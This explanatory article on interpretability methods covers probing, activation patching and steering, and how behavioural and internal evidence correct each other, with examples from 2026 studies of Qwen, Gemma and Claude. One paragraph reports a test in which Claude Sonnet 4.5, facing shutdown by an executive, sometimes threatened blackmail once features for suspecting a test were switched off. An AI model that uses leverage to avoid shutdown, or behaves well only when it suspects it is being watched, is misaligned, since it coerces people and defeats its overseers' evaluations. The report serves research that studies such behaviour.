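Citing the right fact is some evidence that a model used it, but a matched pair of prompts, one with the fact and one without, gives better evidence. If a model sells a losing investment just as often after the tester removes the tax rule, the tax wasn't the reason, even if the model said it was. Newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible steps, so testers have less text to check.

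### Reading activity and changing it

Researchers can also look for a feature in a model's activations by probing. They record the activations on many texts, label each text, and train a simple program to predict the label from the activations. If the program also predicts the labels of new texts, the activations contain information about the label, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Buchanan and Foster's internal scores have a similar limit, since they show how strongly a model prefers an asset but not why.

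To find what causes an output, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes. In an experiment from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Before Claude answered, they found a pattern of activity linked to the word "soccer", and Claude then said "soccer". To test whether the pattern affected the answer or only reflected Claude's choice, they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", and Claude said "rugby".

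Reading a model's activations without changing them can add little. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. They gave the agent three tools that describe activations in words, and none improved its predictions. The descriptions usually covered both the edited detail and the behaviour, but in cases where the detail caused the behaviour, one tool's descriptions explicitly identified it as the cause only 0.6% of the time.

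A behavioural test revealed the cause in one of their examples. The function randomNum(max, min) picks a whole number from 0 up to, but not including, the first input and then adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B answered 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. The names don't affect the arithmetic, so this matched pair shows that the model had responded to what functions with inputs named "max" and "min" usually do.

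### Patience in a small model

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) combined probing and intervention to study how a model chooses between the near and the distant future. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which answers without a separate reasoning stage.

They first trained a probe to distinguish short-term from long-term choices in texts that didn't mention time explicitly. At layer 26, it was right on 99.2% of new examples. When they shuffled the labels before training, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the original probe wasn't just finding patterns in noise. The original probe's accuracy also stayed above 95% on texts that did mention time.

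Next, for each of 71 contrasting pairs of prompts, they copied the activations of one component at a time from one prompt's run into the other's. Four components had much larger effects than the rest. The strongest was the part of layer 24 that moves information between words. Replacing its activations removed a little over half the difference between the model's responses to the two prompts.

Finally, the researchers used the probe's result to build a pattern they could add to the model's activations, a method called steering. Adding it at layer 22 raised the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one from about 1.2:1 to about 4:1. When the model gave open-ended advice to a team facing a major challenge, it wrote more about resilience and shared purpose when steered one way, and more about deadlines and urgency when steered the other.

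The probe worked best at layer 26, but steering the model there had little effect, so the probe alone would have been a poor guide to where to steer. Another language model rated the advice on a 20-point scale from short-term to long-term thinking. The strongest push towards the short term moved the rating by 5.7 points at layer 19 but only 0.1 at layer 26. Perhaps layer 26 mostly carries a result that earlier layers have already computed.

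In a separate experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to give reasons before choosing between money today and a larger amount later. Given the profile of a heroin user, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later amount rose to $925. It wrote almost the same explanation both times, including that it would prefer the $47. In another case, it wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then answered "later". The researchers call such reasoning a "post-hoc justification engine", meaning that it defends a choice instead of producing it.

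Anyone with a definite threshold switches at some dollar, so a switch between $924 and $925 isn't strange in itself. It is more telling that the model's reasons supported taking the money today even when it chose to wait. Still, writing reasons clearly changed its choices, even though the reasons were bad. Without a profile, Qwen3-4B had a switching point on 26 of 27 questions when it answered directly, but on only 10 when it wrote reasons first. On one question, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. This evidence is entirely behavioural, since it comes from comparing the explanations with the answers.

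### Tracing a step that the model doesn't write

Anthropic also traced an inference in which Claude doesn't write out the intermediate step. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8 without mentioning a spider. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) says it is unclear whether models work through such questions one step at a time or store the combined relation. A model could have learned directly that web-spinning animals have eight legs.

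To find out, the researchers needed to recognise "spider" in the activations. They measured how a small change at one layer affects the words a model is likely to produce, both immediately and later, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gave each word its own pattern. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through Claude's processing, and when the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6. So the second step had used the result of the first. Swapping "France" for "China" in the same way changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China.

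When the researchers removed the most active of these patterns throughout a text, Claude could still write fluently and find facts in a passage, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. This is strong evidence that the two kinds of task depend on partly different activity. The patterns aren't used only for reasoning, though, because removing them also made summaries and rhyming poems much worse. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes the method as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, the method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

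A multi-step inference can still be pattern matching. Given the version of the riddle in which the cowboy leaves on Monday, a model might first recognise the riddle and then recall that the horse is called Friday. Neither step depends on the day he leaves.

The same method can show whether a good answer depends on an irrelevant fact. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never threatened blackmail, but patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything. When the researchers turned off the patterns linked to suspecting a test, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour apparently depended partly on recognising the test, which has no bearing on whether blackmail is wrong.

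### Many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examined how several models do arithmetic internally and found what it calls a bag of heuristics. Individual neurons, the units that make up a layer, respond to narrow patterns in the numbers and make particular answers more likely. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which disabling such neurons severely damaged a model's arithmetic but left many of its other abilities mostly intact.

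This might sound like proof that the models don't really add. But narrow rules can produce the right answer together, as two invented ones show for 47 + 28:

- If the first number is from 46 to 49 and the second from 26 to 29, favour answers from 72 to 78.
- If the last digits are 7 and 8, favour answers that end in 5.

Only 75 fits both. If the second number becomes 29, another rule for the digits 7 and 9 favours answers that end in 6, giving 76. The answer changes with the numbers but would stay the same if the question were about pears instead of apples. This meets the definition of case-specific reasoning, but only within the range that the rules cover. A tester can find the limits of that range by trying more numbers, which is easier than finding every rule.

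### Separating recall from reasoning

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the latest attempt to distinguish recall from reasoning inside a model. The researchers treat the two as ends of a continuum that depends on how much a model has to transform information to reach an answer. They sorted 24 sets of questions by whether answering them mostly requires recall or reasoning. They found systematic differences in internal activity between the two groups, but make no claim about causes.

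One of their measures is attention entropy, which is low when a model focuses on a few words and high when it spreads its attention widely:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where each p is the share of attention that one word receives. If a model attends equally to every word, H is about 3.0 for a 20-word question and 5.3 for a 200-word one. Longer questions can therefore score higher whether or not they require more reasoning.

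*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) discusses an earlier claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls the balance between reasoning and memorisation. According to the paper, one direction can separate questions that call for reasoning from questions that call for factual recall. But this doesn't show that it can separate two ways of answering the same question. A model can answer the Monday riddle by counting days or by recalling the horse, and a measure that only classifies the question would give the same result for both. A better test would compare the model's activity across repeated right and wrong attempts at that riddle, then intervene on the difference to see whether it controls the answer.

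A feature that matters in one task may also matter less in another. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues used prompts with stated deadlines, changing activations had strong effects in many parts of the network. Without deadlines, the effects were weaker and mostly confined to two layers. This contrast is tentative because they had only ten pairs without deadlines, but it is a reason not to assume that a mechanism found with one kind of question also handles another kind.

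### How each kind of evidence can correct the other

The same study shows why researchers need both kinds of evidence. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked their model to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. In some prompts, the deadline was one, two or five years away, so only the smaller payment could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger payment in 47–53% of these cases.

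The model's activations arranged deadlines in order, from seconds to centuries, so they contained information about the deadline that didn't show in these answers. This doesn't prove that the model used the deadline to decide, so the researchers tested that by reversing the order of the two options. With deadlines of one to five years, the model gave the same answer in both orders at most 6% of the time, because it nearly always chose whichever option came first rather than basing its choice on the deadline.

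Claude Opus 4.7 always chose the smaller payment, $20,000, when the deadline was under ten years, and nearly always chose the larger one when it was ten years or more. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute this to a fixed ten-year cutoff rather than to reasoning about when the money would arrive. Their test can't distinguish these explanations, because the larger payment also arrives after exactly ten years. A tester could move the larger payment to year seven and set a deadline of eight years. A model with a fixed cutoff would still choose the smaller payment, while one that checked the dates could choose the larger.
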